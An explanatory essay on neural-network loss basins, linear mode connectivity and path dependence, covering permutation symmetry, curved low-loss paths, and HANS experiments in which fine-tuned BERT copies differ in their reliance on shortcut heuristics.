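# Loss-surface basins and model behaviour under distribution shift

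## What a loss basin is, and what it is claimed to predict

A loss basin is a set of settings of a neural network's weights with no ridge of higher error on the straight line between any two of them. Researchers took an interest in basins partly because two networks with the same training recipe and data can score alike on an ordinary test and still behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. If the two lie in different basins, a developer might be able to use the basin to predict how each will behave.

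In most photograph collections, the background is correlated with the object. Cows, for instance, mostly stand on grass. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) points out that an image classifier can therefore find the right label from the object's shape or from its background. Both kinds of model do well on in-distribution photographs, meaning ones from the same source as the training data. A photograph of a cow on a beach is out-of-distribution, and the model that relies on background will probably get it wrong. A distribution shift is a change between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later given.

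Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) reported in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* that text classifiers differing only in the random choices made during training can end up in separate basins, and that these basins correspond to the strategies the classifiers use.

### Weights, loss and training

A neural network turns an input into an output using a long list of numbers, its weights. ResNet-20, a small image classifier studied in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019), has about 274,000 of them. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a dataset. For classifiers, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label, averaged over all examples. A loss of 0 means the network gave every correct label a probability of 100 per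 cent. A loss of 0.30 corresponds to a typical probability of about 74 per cent on the correct label, and a loss of 0.90 to about 41 per cent.

Here $\theta$ is the list of all the weights, and $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ is the loss on a fixed dataset. The function $\mathcal{L}$ is called the loss surface, and its height at each setting of the weights is the loss. We could draw the surface as a landscape of hills and valleys if there were only two weights, but with 274,000 we can only draw slices through it. The surface also depends on the dataset, so the same network has different loss surfaces for its training and test data.

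Training is a walk downhill on this surface. At each step the training program takes a small batch of examples, works out the direction $g$ in which the loss on that batch rises fastest (the gradient), and moves the weights a little the other way:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, g$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of each step. Frankle and colleagues trained ResNet-20 for 63,000 steps with 128 images in each batch. The method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD) because the batches are random samples. Two runs that start from the same weights but use the examples in a different order take different steps and arrive at different weights.

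Many models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, a developer trains the network on a large general dataset. In fine-tuning, the developer continues from the pretrained weights on a smaller dataset for one task, often with a new final layer, called a head, that produces the task's labels. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run. When a network is trained from scratch, those choices include all the initial weights. In the fine-tuning runs that Juneja and colleagues compared, models for the same task differed only in the head's initial weights and the order of the data, both set by the seed.

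### The straight line between two models

Two networks of the same design have equally long lists of weights, so one can mix the lists number by number. For models with weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ and any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, straight-line (linear) interpolation gives

$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives model A, $\alpha = 0$ gives model B, and $\alpha = \tfrac12$ gives the average of their weights. Every mixture is a complete network whose loss can be measured without further training. But a network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so averaging two good models can easily produce a bad one.

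The loss barrier measures how bad the mixtures get. Juneja and colleagues took their formula from Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*. It compares the loss of each mixture with the same mixture of the two models' own losses:

$$B(\theta_A,\theta_B) = \max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(\alpha\theta_A+(1-\alpha)\theta_B\big) - \big(\alpha\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_A)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_B)\big)\Big]$$

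The second term is the baseline, the loss one would see if it changed evenly from one model to the other. Suppose model A has a loss of 0.30, model B has a loss of 0.34, and the average of the two models has a loss of 0.90. The baseline at the midpoint is $\tfrac12(0.30)+\tfrac12(0.34)=0.32$, so the barrier there is $0.90-0.32=0.58$. The barrier for the pair is the largest such gap over all mixtures, so it is at least 0.58. On a two-label task, a classifier that has learnt nothing and gives each label a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69, which is lower than the averaged model's loss.

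Papers define the barrier slightly differently. Frankle and colleagues subtract the mean of the two endpoint losses at every point on the line, and *BUMP* (2026) does the same. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses the sloping baseline in the formula above. The two baselines are equal at the midpoint but can differ slightly elsewhere. For example, if the endpoint losses are 0.30 and 0.34 and the loss changes linearly between them, the sloping baseline gives a barrier of zero and the mean gives 0.02. The difference hardly matters when barriers are large and the endpoint losses are close.

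Two models have linear mode connectivity when the straight line between them shows no loss barrier. A "mode" here is a trained, low-loss setting of the weights. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) credits Frankle and colleagues with the term. In practice, "no barrier" means a barrier below some tolerance. Frankle and colleagues measured the error rate, the share of examples the model gets wrong, instead of the loss. They tested 30 evenly spaced points on each line and counted a rise in error of less than 2 per cent as no barrier.

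A basin extends the idea from pairs to sets. Juneja and colleagues call a convex set of weight settings (one that contains the straight line between any two of its members) an $\epsilon$-convex basin if, for any settings $w_1,\dots,w_k$ in it and any mixing proportions $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_k$ that are non-negative and sum to 1,

$$\mathcal{L}\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i w_i\Big) \le \epsilon + \sum_i \alpha_i\,\mathcal{L}(w_i)$$

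Here $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. For two settings, the condition is that the barrier between them is at most $\epsilon$. For three or more, checking every pair is not enough, because the barriers along all three edges of a triangle between models can be small while the loss in the middle is high.

This definition allows a basin to have sloping sides. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, had noted that researchers often use the word "basin" loosely, and gave a stricter definition in which the loss must be nearly the same across most of the set and must rise outside it. Their basin is roughly the flat floor of a valley. Juneja and colleagues included the slopes because they were interested in whether a group of models has straight, downhill routes to the same low points.

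Both definitions depend on straight lines. Earlier work had found that curved paths of low loss generally connect separately trained networks, and Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, call the picture of isolated basins incomplete for that reason. If any low-loss path were enough, nearly all trained models would share one basin, and the term would not distinguish between them. Two models in different basins, in the sense used by Neyshabur and by Juneja and their colleagues, may therefore still be connected by a curved path of low loss, even though the loss rises along the straight line between them.

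### Reordered neurons

A barrier can also appear between two networks that behave identically. Hidden layers have permutation symmetry, which means that swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the network's list of weights but not the function it computes.

A network with two hidden neurons is enough to see the effect. Let it compute

$$f(x) = 2\max(0,\,x) + 5\max(0,\,3x)$$

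so that the neurons have incoming weights 1 and 3 and outgoing weights 2 and 5. For $x=1$ the output is $2+15=17$. The reordered network has incoming weights 3 and 1 and outgoing weights 5 and 2, and its output is again 17 for $x=1$ and the same as before for every other input. Now average the two lists. Both incoming weights become 2 and both outgoing weights become 3.5, and the output for $x=1$ is $3.5\cdot2+3.5\cdot2=14$. Averaging two copies of one function has produced a different function, and if the original fitted its data well, the average will fit worse.

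For a layer of any size, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, write the reordering with a permutation matrix $P$, a table of zeros and ones that shuffles a list. If layer $\ell$ has weights $W_\ell$ and constant terms $b_\ell$, then replacing

$$W_\ell \to P\,W_\ell,\qquad b_\ell \to P\,b_\ell,\qquad W_{\ell+1} \to W_{\ell+1}P^{\top}$$

leaves the output unchanged for every input. The number of such reorderings is enormous. Ainsworth and colleagues count about $10^{3498}$ for a simple network with three layers of 512 neurons and about $10^{55109}$ for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Two networks trained from different random weights have no reason to settle on the same ordering.

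Entezari and colleagues conjectured that this accounts for most barriers, so that the solutions SGD finds will probably have no barrier between them once their neurons are suitably reordered. Ainsworth and colleagues built methods that search for a reordering of one model's neurons to match another's, and used them to remove the barrier between two independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, matching lowered the barrier a good deal but did not remove it. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed an artificial pair of solutions that no reordering connects. SGD does not normally reach such solutions, so the pair does not refute the conjecture, but it shows that the single basin results from how people train networks and does not follow from the networks' design. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural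 networks modulo permutation* (2024) adds another limit, because existing evidence showed only that networks can be aligned pair by pair. This is weaker than finding a single reordering for each network that connects it with all the others at once.

A raw barrier between two networks trained from scratch is thus poor evidence that they behave differently, since it may reflect only the order of their neurons. A barrier between fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model is better evidence, because the copies start with their neurons in the same order and usually change much less. A careful comparison still has to rule out reordering. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* describes further symmetries in transformers, the design behind most language models.

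### Why researchers expected fine-tuned models to share a basin

Frankle and colleagues asked how much the random order of the data determines the outcome of a training run. They trained each of several image classifiers for $k$ steps, made two copies, and trained both to the end with different data orders and different random alterations of the images. Then they measured the error along the straight line between the weights of the finished copies. When $k=0$, the copies shared only their initial weights, and the error stayed low along the line for just one network, a small one for handwritten digits. For the others, the error rose to the level of random guessing.

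A short period of shared training changed this. Copies of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 ended up linearly connected if they separated after 2,000 steps, or 3 per cent of training. ResNet-50 on ImageNet needed about 20 per cent. Copies that separate later also have less time to drift apart, which might have explained the result by itself, but the result held in the CIFAR-10 experiments when Frankle and colleagues gave every pair a full-length run after the split. The ImageNet results depend on whether the loss surface is measured on training or test data. On training data, ResNet-50 copies had to share more training before they ended up connected, and copies of a second large network, Inception-v3, did not end up connected at all within the range examined.

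Fine-tuning looks like an extreme version of this experiment, because the two runs share all of pretraining. Neyshabur and colleagues tested this by taking image models pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuning them on chest X-rays and on photographs, clip art and quick drawings of everyday objects. Two fine-tuning runs from the same pretrained weights generally had no barrier between them, and some mixtures of their weights did slightly better than either model. Two runs from random weights had clear barriers between them, even when both started from the same random weights.

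The models in a fine-tuned pair also made more of the same mistakes and had more similar internal features than models trained from random weights. On clip art, the distance between the fine-tuned models' weights was 178, against 822 for the randomly initialised pair. On chest X-rays the gap was much narrower, 200 against 255, but there was still a barrier between the randomly initialised models. This was early evidence that models in one basin behave alike. However, it doesn't show how much of the similarity was due to the basin, because the fine-tuned models also shared everything they had learned in pretraining.

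Neyshabur and colleagues limited their study to images and wrote that transfer to text tasks differs in character. Some later authors dropped this limit. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) presents the finding as a theorem that all models fine-tuned from one checkpoint (a saved set of weights) stay in its basin, even on different tasks, although the original result was experimental. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) more carefully treats a long shared history as a reason to expect linear connections between fine-tuned language models, but not as a guarantee for an arbitrary pair.

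In 2022, Juneja and colleagues found exceptions to this expectation, which they called widely accepted. Some pairs of their fine-tuned text classifiers had large barriers between them, although every model had started from the same pretrained version of BERT, a language model from Google.

### Prediction and cause

Juneja and colleagues make a predictive claim and a stronger, causal one. In the body of the paper, they write that a model's basin is "far more predictive" of how it generalises than its sharpness, which is how much the loss rises when the weights move slightly away from a minimum. In the abstract, they write that the geometry of the loss surface "can guide models towards different heuristic functions".

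The forecasting claim is fairly modest. If many models differ only in their seed, sorting them into basins using in-distribution loss alone should predict which will do badly on a diagnostic set, a test built so that a model relying on a particular shortcut gives wrong answers. Whatever the reason for this link, a developer who has no out-of-distribution examples could use it to spot models that are likely to fail on them.

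Juneja and colleagues suggest that the shape of the loss surface steers training. On their account, a run that starts down one side of a ridge stays there and ends with the strategy found on that side. They describe basins as trapping some of the runs. This goes beyond the trivial fact that a network's weights, and so its position on the surface, determine its strategy. If this causal claim is right, lowering the ridge, or pushing a run across it early on, should change the strategy the model ends up with.

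The same correlation could arise even if the basin does not influence the model's strategy. The seed may determine, in the first few hundred steps, which features of the text a model learns, and those features may then determine both its score on the diagnostic set and where its weights end up. In that case the barrier between basins is a by-product, and removing it would not change the strategy. Alternatively, the difference in strategy may cause the barrier, because averaging the weights of two networks that reach their answers in different ways may produce a network that performs poorly.

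Lubana and colleagues call two models mechanistically similar when the same set of changes to the input leaves the loss of both unaffected, as with two classifiers that both ignore the background and depend on shape. They argue that if two models have no linear connection, even after allowing for symmetries such as reordered neurons, then they must be mechanistically dissimilar. This is a logical implication, not a causal claim. A barrier would justify concluding that the models work differently, whether the barrier kept the two training runs apart or the different ways of working produced the barrier. To find out which, an experimenter has to change the loss surface, or move a run across it, while holding the data and the starting weights fixed.

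## The argument that the loss surface steers generalisation

The causal claim of Juneja and colleagues depends on a chain of five steps:

1. Several strategies fit the training data about equally well.
2. Models that use different strategies lie in different basins.
3. Random choices early in training put each run in one of these basins.
4. The barriers around a basin keep the run there.
5. So the loss surface determines which strategy the finished model uses.

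The argument's main example is natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. "The dog scared the cat" implies "The cat was scared by the dog", but not "The dog was scared by the cat". A model that follows the grammar can tell these apart, while a model that only checks whether both sentences use the same words will accept both. If few pairs in the training data expose this shortcut, both models can have a low loss. The evidence that the two kinds of model also lie in different basins is a correlation among fine-tuned BERT models.

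Later work gives good evidence that early randomness selects the basin. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, copied it at a chosen point in training, and changed the copy's weights. They then trained both networks with the same data order and all other randomness fixed, so any final difference came from that change. At the start of training, a change of 0.01 per cent of the scale of the initial weights produced a large barrier between the two trained networks, and altering a single weight was enough. The same changes made 0.5 per cent of the way through training produced much smaller barriers. After the halfway point, only very large changes, about 10 per cent of the initial scale, produced any barrier.

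Reordering the neurons did not lower these barriers. Kwok and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks compute different functions, although a better matching method might still find a reordering that does lower them. The networks' internal features also differed more when the barriers were larger. However, none of these measurements identifies a strategy, so the experiment supports the third step of the argument but provides no evidence about the second.

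For the fourth step, Juneja and colleagues point out that models well inside a basin stayed there as fine-tuning continued. But the barrier may not be why they stayed. If a model would have kept its strategy on a surface with no ridges, the conclusion does not follow, even though every observation behind it is correct.

### Pretraining as a prior over basins

Juneja and colleagues suggest thinking of a pretrained model as a prior over basins, which gives the probability that fine-tuning will end in each one. Training from random weights gives a very spread-out prior. For the pretrained image models that Neyshabur and colleagues studied, nearly all the probability seemed to be on one basin. BERT falls between these, favouring a small number of basins. In the natural language inference experiments, 12 of 100 models ended in the smaller of two clusters, so a rough estimate of BERT's prior for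 that task is 88 per cent for one basin and 12 per cent for the other.

Two conjectures might explain why text differs from images. Image classifiers may be able to rely on local textures and curves, whereas working out a sentence's grammar requires the whole sentence. Training in the earlier image experiments may also have been close to linear in its first stages, which would make it easy for every run to reach the same basin.

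The prior could depend on the length of pretraining, the order of the data, the network's design, and how easily fine-tuning can use each pretrained feature. It also seems to depend on the fine-tuning procedure. When Juneja and colleagues trained the head alone before the rest of the network, the barriers became much smaller and the separate clusters largely disappeared.

Kwok and colleagues found that longer pretraining doesn't always concentrate the prior on a single basin. They fine-tuned MultiBERT, a version of BERT, from checkpoints saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the tasks, the most heavily pretrained checkpoint gave the largest barriers. They saw a similar effect when they fine-tuned OLMo, a more recent language model, on mathematics problems.

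### Two common causes

The ease of using a feature also suggests a different explanation for the correlation. Suppose the random weights of the head happen to make word overlap useful in the first few hundred steps. Training then strengthens the features that detect overlap. Once these features get most of the training examples right, little error remains, so there is little gradient from which to learn grammar. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a post on an AI safety forum, says that features learned early can "screen off" the need for others. Such a model will do badly on pairs where the shortcut fails. Its weights will also have moved in a different direction from those of a model that learnt grammar first. There may well be a barrier between the two, but only as a by-product of what each model learnt early on.

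A simpler explanation may be that some runs are just worse than others. A poor model tends to do badly on both ordinary tests and diagnostic sets, and Entezari and colleagues had found larger barriers between models with higher test error. Juneja and colleagues examined this explanation in an appendix. For each of three tasks, they compared the models in the smaller cluster with the average of the larger one. The table gives the gap for the best model in the smaller cluster, in standard deviations of the larger cluster's scores.

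| Task | Ordinary test | Diagnostic set |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI: does one sentence imply another? | 1.0 below | 1.3 below |
| QQP: do two questions mean the same? | 5.0 below | 0.6 below |
| CoLA: is a sentence acceptable English? | 0.06 below | 2.6 above |

If the clusters differed only in overall quality, the gap between them should be at least as clear on the ordinary test as on the diagnostic set. On CoLA it plainly isn't, but the smaller cluster there contains only one of the 48 models. On MNLI, the natural language inference task, the gap is only slightly clearer on the diagnostic set. On QQP it is far clearer on the ordinary test, and Juneja and colleagues concede that the diagnostic set may not capture the real difference between the QQP basins.

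Their best argument against the quality account concerns another shortcut, assuming that a sentence implies any phrase that forms a grammatical unit within it. Models that avoid this shortcut tend to do worse on ordinary MNLI examples. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the MNLI clusters differ in their sensitivity to grammar, since a model has to recognise grammatical units before it can misuse them. This reading is reasonable for MNLI, but overall quality remains a serious alternative explanation for QQP. A further complication is that they measured ordinary performance on the validation data they had used to find the clusters.

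### Two toy cases

Two models with two weights each show that a barrier does not logically imply different behaviour, and that a flat line does not imply the same behaviour.

Take a network with one hidden neuron that multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$, so that $f(x)=w_1w_2x$. Train it on the single example $x=1$, with correct output 1. Using squared error, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(w_1,w_2)=(w_1w_2-1)^2$$

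The settings $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ both have zero loss, and both compute $f(x)=x$. On the straight line between them the weights are $(t,t)$, with $t$ running from $-1$ to $1$, and the loss is $(t^2-1)^2$. The loss reaches 1 at the midpoint, $(0,0)$, so a barrier of height 1 separates the two networks even though they give the same output on every input, in-distribution or not. The barrier comes from a symmetry, since flipping the sign of both weights leaves the function unchanged. This is why Lubana and colleagues allow for symmetries before inferring from a barrier that two models work differently.

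The other case has two input features and $f(x_1,x_2)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. Let $x_1$ stand for a cow's shape and $x_2$ for a grassy background, and suppose they are equal in every training example, with the correct output equal to both. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}(w_1,w_2)=c\,(w_1+w_2-1)^2$$

where $c$ is the average of $x_1^2$ over the training examples. The weights $(1,0)$ use only shape and the weights $(0,1)$ use only background. Every mixture of the two has weights that add up to 1, so the loss is zero all along the line. The two models therefore share a basin in the sense that Juneja and colleagues use. Yet for a cow on a beach, with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$, the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

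This example also shows that a run can keep its initial strategy throughout training without a barrier to trap it. The loss has the same slope with respect to both weights, so gradient descent changes them by equal amounts and the difference $w_1-w_2$ stays constant. A run that starts at $(0.6,\,0)$ ends at $(0.8,\,0.2)$ and relies mostly on shape, while one that starts at $(0,\,0.6)$ ends at $(0.2,\,0.8)$ and relies mostly on background.

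Real networks in one basin can differ too. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) studied ensembles, which combine the predictions of several networks and benefit when the networks differ. Confining the networks to one basin made the ensembles worse, but also training them to imitate networks from other basins recovered much of the lost performance within a single basin. The correlation that Juneja and colleagues found therefore comes from where ordinary training ends up, not from the definition of a basin.

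### Curved paths around the barriers

A loss barrier on the straight line between two solutions does not necessarily stop a training run, because the run can go around it. In 2018, two groups independently found that low-loss paths around these barriers generally exist.

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained pairs of image classifiers from different random weights. On the straight line between two networks of the standard VGG-16 design, the test error on CIFAR-10 reached 90 per cent, no better than guessing among ten categories. They looked for a path made of two straight segments, keeping the trained networks fixed at the ends and treating the bend as a set of weights to train. At each step their program picked a random point on the path, measured the loss there, and moved the bend to reduce it. One bend was enough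 to keep the training loss and test error nearly constant along the path.

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, started with a straight chain of intermediate networks and bent it towards lower loss. They too found nearly flat paths, and concluded that trained networks are better thought of as points on "a single connected manifold of low loss" than as the bottoms of separate valleys. The evidence long came almost entirely from classifiers, but in 2026 Yao and colleagues found such paths for an image generator and a small model that matches images with captions.

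Spare neurons make these detours possible. In the one-neuron network above, every path from $(1,1)$ to $(-1,-1)$ has to pass through a point where $w_1=0$, and the loss there is 1. Add a second neuron, so that $f(x)=(w_1w_2+w_3w_4)\,x$, and the barrier on the straight line from $(1,1,0,0)$ to $(-1,-1,0,0)$ is still 1. But now there is a way round:

$$(1,1,0,0)\to(1,1,1,0)\to(1,0,1,1)\to(-1,0,1,1)\to(-1,-1,1,0)\to(-1,-1,0,0)$$

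The quantity $w_1w_2+w_3w_4$ equals 1 at every point on these five segments, so the loss is zero throughout. The second neuron produces the output while the first changes sign, and then the first produces it again. Draxler and colleagues cite earlier work on a small network in which high barriers between solutions disappeared as the hidden layer grew beyond three neurons.

These paths can connect networks that compute different functions. Draxler and colleagues found that, for the larger designs, the sets of test images that two networks got wrong overlapped by at most 70 per cent. Garipov and colleagues combined the network at one end of a curve with another taken 40 per cent of the way along it, and the pair performed as well as an ensemble of the two independently trained endpoints. A network can therefore change its predictions substantially while its loss stays low. Lubana and colleagues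 found curved paths even between models that rely on different features.

This is a serious objection to the fourth step of the steering argument. If basins are not enclosed by regions of high loss, the barrier along the straight line between them does not by itself explain why a training run stays in one basin.

#### Why a run might not take the detour

The existence of a path does not mean that training will follow it. Garipov and colleagues had to search for theirs with both ends already known. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, offer a reason why ordinary training tends not to move along these paths. They imagine a valley with a level floor whose sides become steeper in one direction:

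$$V(x,y)=\tfrac12\,g(y)\,x^2$$

Here $y$ is the position along the valley, $x$ is the position across it, and $g(y)$ is the steepness of the sides. The floor, at $x=0$, has the same height everywhere. Noise in SGD keeps pushing the weights slightly up the sides, where the surface slopes back towards the floor and also slightly towards the wider part of the valley. Averaged over many steps, the weights move as if the floor had a height proportional to $T\ln g(y)$, where $T$ is the strength of the noise. The effect grows with larger learning rates and smaller batches, which increase $T$, and vanishes without noise.

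Di Carlo and colleagues found that the low-loss paths between image classifiers do become more sharply curved away from the ends. They then trained networks placed partway along a path, returning the weights to the path every few steps. The networks drifted back to the nearer end, even where this slightly increased the loss. They drifted faster with smaller batches or a larger learning rate, as the theory predicts.

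This makes confinement more plausible, though the test was artificial. Networks that were free to leave the path did so, and moved in other directions. The result also changes the steering argument. Noise and curvature together are now what keeps a run in place, and the loss barrier on the straight line is at most a sign of their combined effect. Di Carlo and colleagues suggest that the same effect may separate models that generalise from models that overfit, and cite Juneja and colleagues in support, but they did not test this.

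#### What happens to the strategy along a curve

In appendix D, Juneja and colleagues connected a heuristic model to a generalising one with a curved path on which the ordinary MNLI loss stayed nearly constant. They also measured the loss along this path on a diagnostic set of sentence pairs for which word overlap gives the wrong answer. This diagnostic loss peaked partway along. On the straight line between such models, the ordinary loss peaked, with no matching peak in the diagnostic loss.

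The curved path therefore runs through models that do worse on the diagnostic set than the generalising model at its end, although their ordinary loss is almost the same. This gives some support to the claim that basins are informative, because it shows that the strategy can change along a flat curved path and that straight lines may be the better test. But it also casts some doubt on the idea that the loss surface determines the strategy. Juneja and colleagues remark that gradient descent seems to find generalising models even though the surrounding low-loss region contains many heuristic ones. If so, something other than the height of the surface must explain why training ends at one model rather than another. The explanation could be noise, curvature or the order in which the model learned its features.

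### Whether visible basins mark distinct algorithms

The second step of the argument assumes that a model in a given basin uses one identifiable strategy. *Visible loss landscape basins don’t correspond to distinct algorithms*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes this using grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later begins to generalise. The standard example is a small network that learns to add numbers and take the remainder after division. A natural picture is that the network stays in a memorising basin until training happens to reach a path to a generalising one.

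The post argues that this picture is wrong. When Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed such a network, they found that the circuits for the general method had begun to form almost at the start of training, while memorised answers still determined nearly all of the output. The network was learning two algorithms at once, and its performance improved suddenly when the general one became accurate enough to determine the output instead. On this view, the visible shape of the surface reflects whichever algorithm currently has the most influence on the loss, and reveals little about what else is developing.

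One commenter replied that a basin should be understood as a region in which every point implements the same algorithm. Each new piece of circuitry then moves the network into another basin, and it may pass through dozens before it generalises. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "basin" means. If points in a basin share an algorithm by definition, the correspondence between basins and algorithms can't be evidence that the loss surface steers generalisation. If a basin is instead a region where straight lines between points cross no loss barrier, the correspondence has to be tested empirically, and the shape-and-background model shows that it doesn't always hold.

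Another commenter asked how the post fitted with the work of Juneja, Lubana and their colleagues. The reply, which seems right, was that linearly connected models do seem to run similar algorithms, but that there is little reason to expect training to follow a straight line. The grokking result weakens the inference from a model's present basin to its future behaviour, because a second strategy may be growing without yet affecting the loss much. It does not refute a correlation between basin and behaviour among finished models, and the post leaves open whether the result extends beyond small networks with far more weights than they need.

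### Why path dependence matters for forecasting

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. When path dependence is high, a small early change can alter how the finished model generalises, whereas when it is low, training reaches much the same result regardless of these details. The post gives an abundance of low-loss paths between dissimilar solutions as a possible reason for low path dependence, but does not establish whether path dependence is high or low in practice.

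The answer affects how to forecast a future AI system's behaviour. The post gives the example of a method that can confirm a model answers questions honestly, but only while the model is below a certain level of ability. If path dependence is high, a reassuring result halfway through training probably still holds at the end, and early corrections are likely to last, but another laboratory following nearly the same recipe may get a model that behaves differently. If path dependence is low, two laboratories can expect similar models, but late changes may invalidate the results of early checks. Forecasters would then do better to ask which final solutions training favours, for instance because they are simple.

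There may be no general answer to whether training is path-dependent. In the comments, one reader argued that some training processes are path-dependent and others are not, which would let developers choose between them. Another pointed out that induction heads, components that help language models continue repeated text, form at around the same point in training across a range of model sizes. *Same features, different encodings*, a 2025 conference talk, compared grokking with steady learning on three simple tasks and reported that networks that learn by different routes can share features but represent them differently.

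Path dependence does not require steering, however. In the shape-and-background model, the surface has no barriers, yet the starting weights completely determine the strategy, and a check at any point in training would predict it perfectly. That may be enough for forecasting, but whether there are barriers matters more to someone who wants to change the outcome. According to the path-dependence post, if a ridge separates two stable solutions, a small push to the weights should fade as training continues, while a large enough push should carry the model over the ridge permanently. The one-neuron network behaves this way. Pushed from $(1,1)$ to $(0.7,\,0.7)$, it returns to $(1,1)$, but pushed to $(-0.3,\,-0.3)$, it goes on to $(-1,-1)$. In the shape-and-background model, by contrast, a push from $(0.8,\,0.2)$ to $(0.7,\,0.3)$ neither fades nor grows, and the model relies a little more on the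 background from then on.

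## How diagnostic sets sort models by strategy

Researchers use diagnostic sets to tell which strategy a model uses, because ordinary test examples rarely expose a shortcut. They can then check whether models in different basins use different strategies.

Juneja and colleagues used a different diagnostic set for each of their three tasks. Their clearest results come from HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a set for natural language inference.

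### The three shortcuts in HANS

Researchers call the first sentence of a natural language inference pair the premise and the second the hypothesis. Each pair in MNLI has one of three labels: entailment if the premise implies the hypothesis, contradiction if it contradicts the hypothesis, and neutral if it does neither. For example, the label for "You outwitted me" and "You have never outwitted me" is contradiction.

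McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MNLI learn to answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis reuses the premise's words in certain ways. They built HANS to test for three such shortcuts:

| Shortcut | Assumes that a premise implies | Pair where it works | Pair where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made from its words | The banker near the judge saw the actor. → The banker saw the actor. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
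| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
| Constituent | any complete grammatical unit within it | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. → The actor slept. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

The shortcuts are nested, since every constituent (a grammatical unit of the premise) is also a subsequence (an unbroken run of its words), and every subsequence uses only the premise's words. To keep the tests separate, McCoy and colleagues excluded subsequence items from the lexical overlap set and constituent items from the subsequence set.

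Training on MNLI does little to discourage these shortcuts. Of its 392,702 training examples, 2,158 support the lexical overlap shortcut and only 261 contradict it. The counts are 1,274 and 72 for subsequence, and 1,004 and 58 for constituent. Even the 261 examples are weak evidence against lexical overlap, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle those with an extra rule about negation and keep the shortcut for everything else.

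McCoy and colleagues generated the HANS dataset from 30 templates, with 1,000 sentence pairs from each. Each shortcut gives the right answer on five templates and the wrong answer on five. They chose vocabulary that would keep the sentences plausible, and used only verbs that appear in the relevant constructions at least 50 times in MNLI. This makes it harder to blame a model's mistakes on strange sentences or unfamiliar verbs.

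The items are harder for people than ordinary MNLI examples, but people and models fail on them differently. Crowd workers were right on 76 per cent of a sample, and three linguists on 97 per cent. The crowd workers did about equally well whether the correct answer was entailment (75 per cent) or non-entailment (77 per cent). The four models that McCoy and colleagues tested, including BERT, were nearly always right on entailment items and usually wrong on non-entailment items. BERT got none of the pairs that swap subject and object right, such as the doctors and the lawyer in the table.

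### One hundred copies of BERT

That zero came from a single fine-tuning run. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI to see how much the result depends on the run. The copies differed only in random seed, and each went through the training data three times.

On ordinary MNLI examples, the copies were very alike. Their accuracy ranged only from 83.6 to 84.8 per cent, and on average any two of them gave the same label to 93.1 per cent of the examples. Of the 9,815 examples, all 100 copies got 6,526 right and all 100 got 526 wrong. On HANS, the results depended heavily on the type of item:

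| Items | Lowest accuracy | Mean | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, shortcut works | 93% | 96% | 98% |
| Lexical overlap, shortcut fails | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Subsequence, shortcut works | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Subsequence, shortcut fails | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| Constituent, shortcut works | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Constituent, shortcut fails | 3% | 13% | 24% |

The copies differed especially widely on lexical overlap items where the shortcut fails, with a gap of 50 percentage points between the worst and best. The gaps on single templates were wider still. Accuracy on subject-object swaps ranged from 0 to 66 per cent, so the zero in the earlier study was partly due to an unlucky run. Accuracy ranged from 4 to 76 per cent on sentences such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", paired with "The doctors saw the manager".

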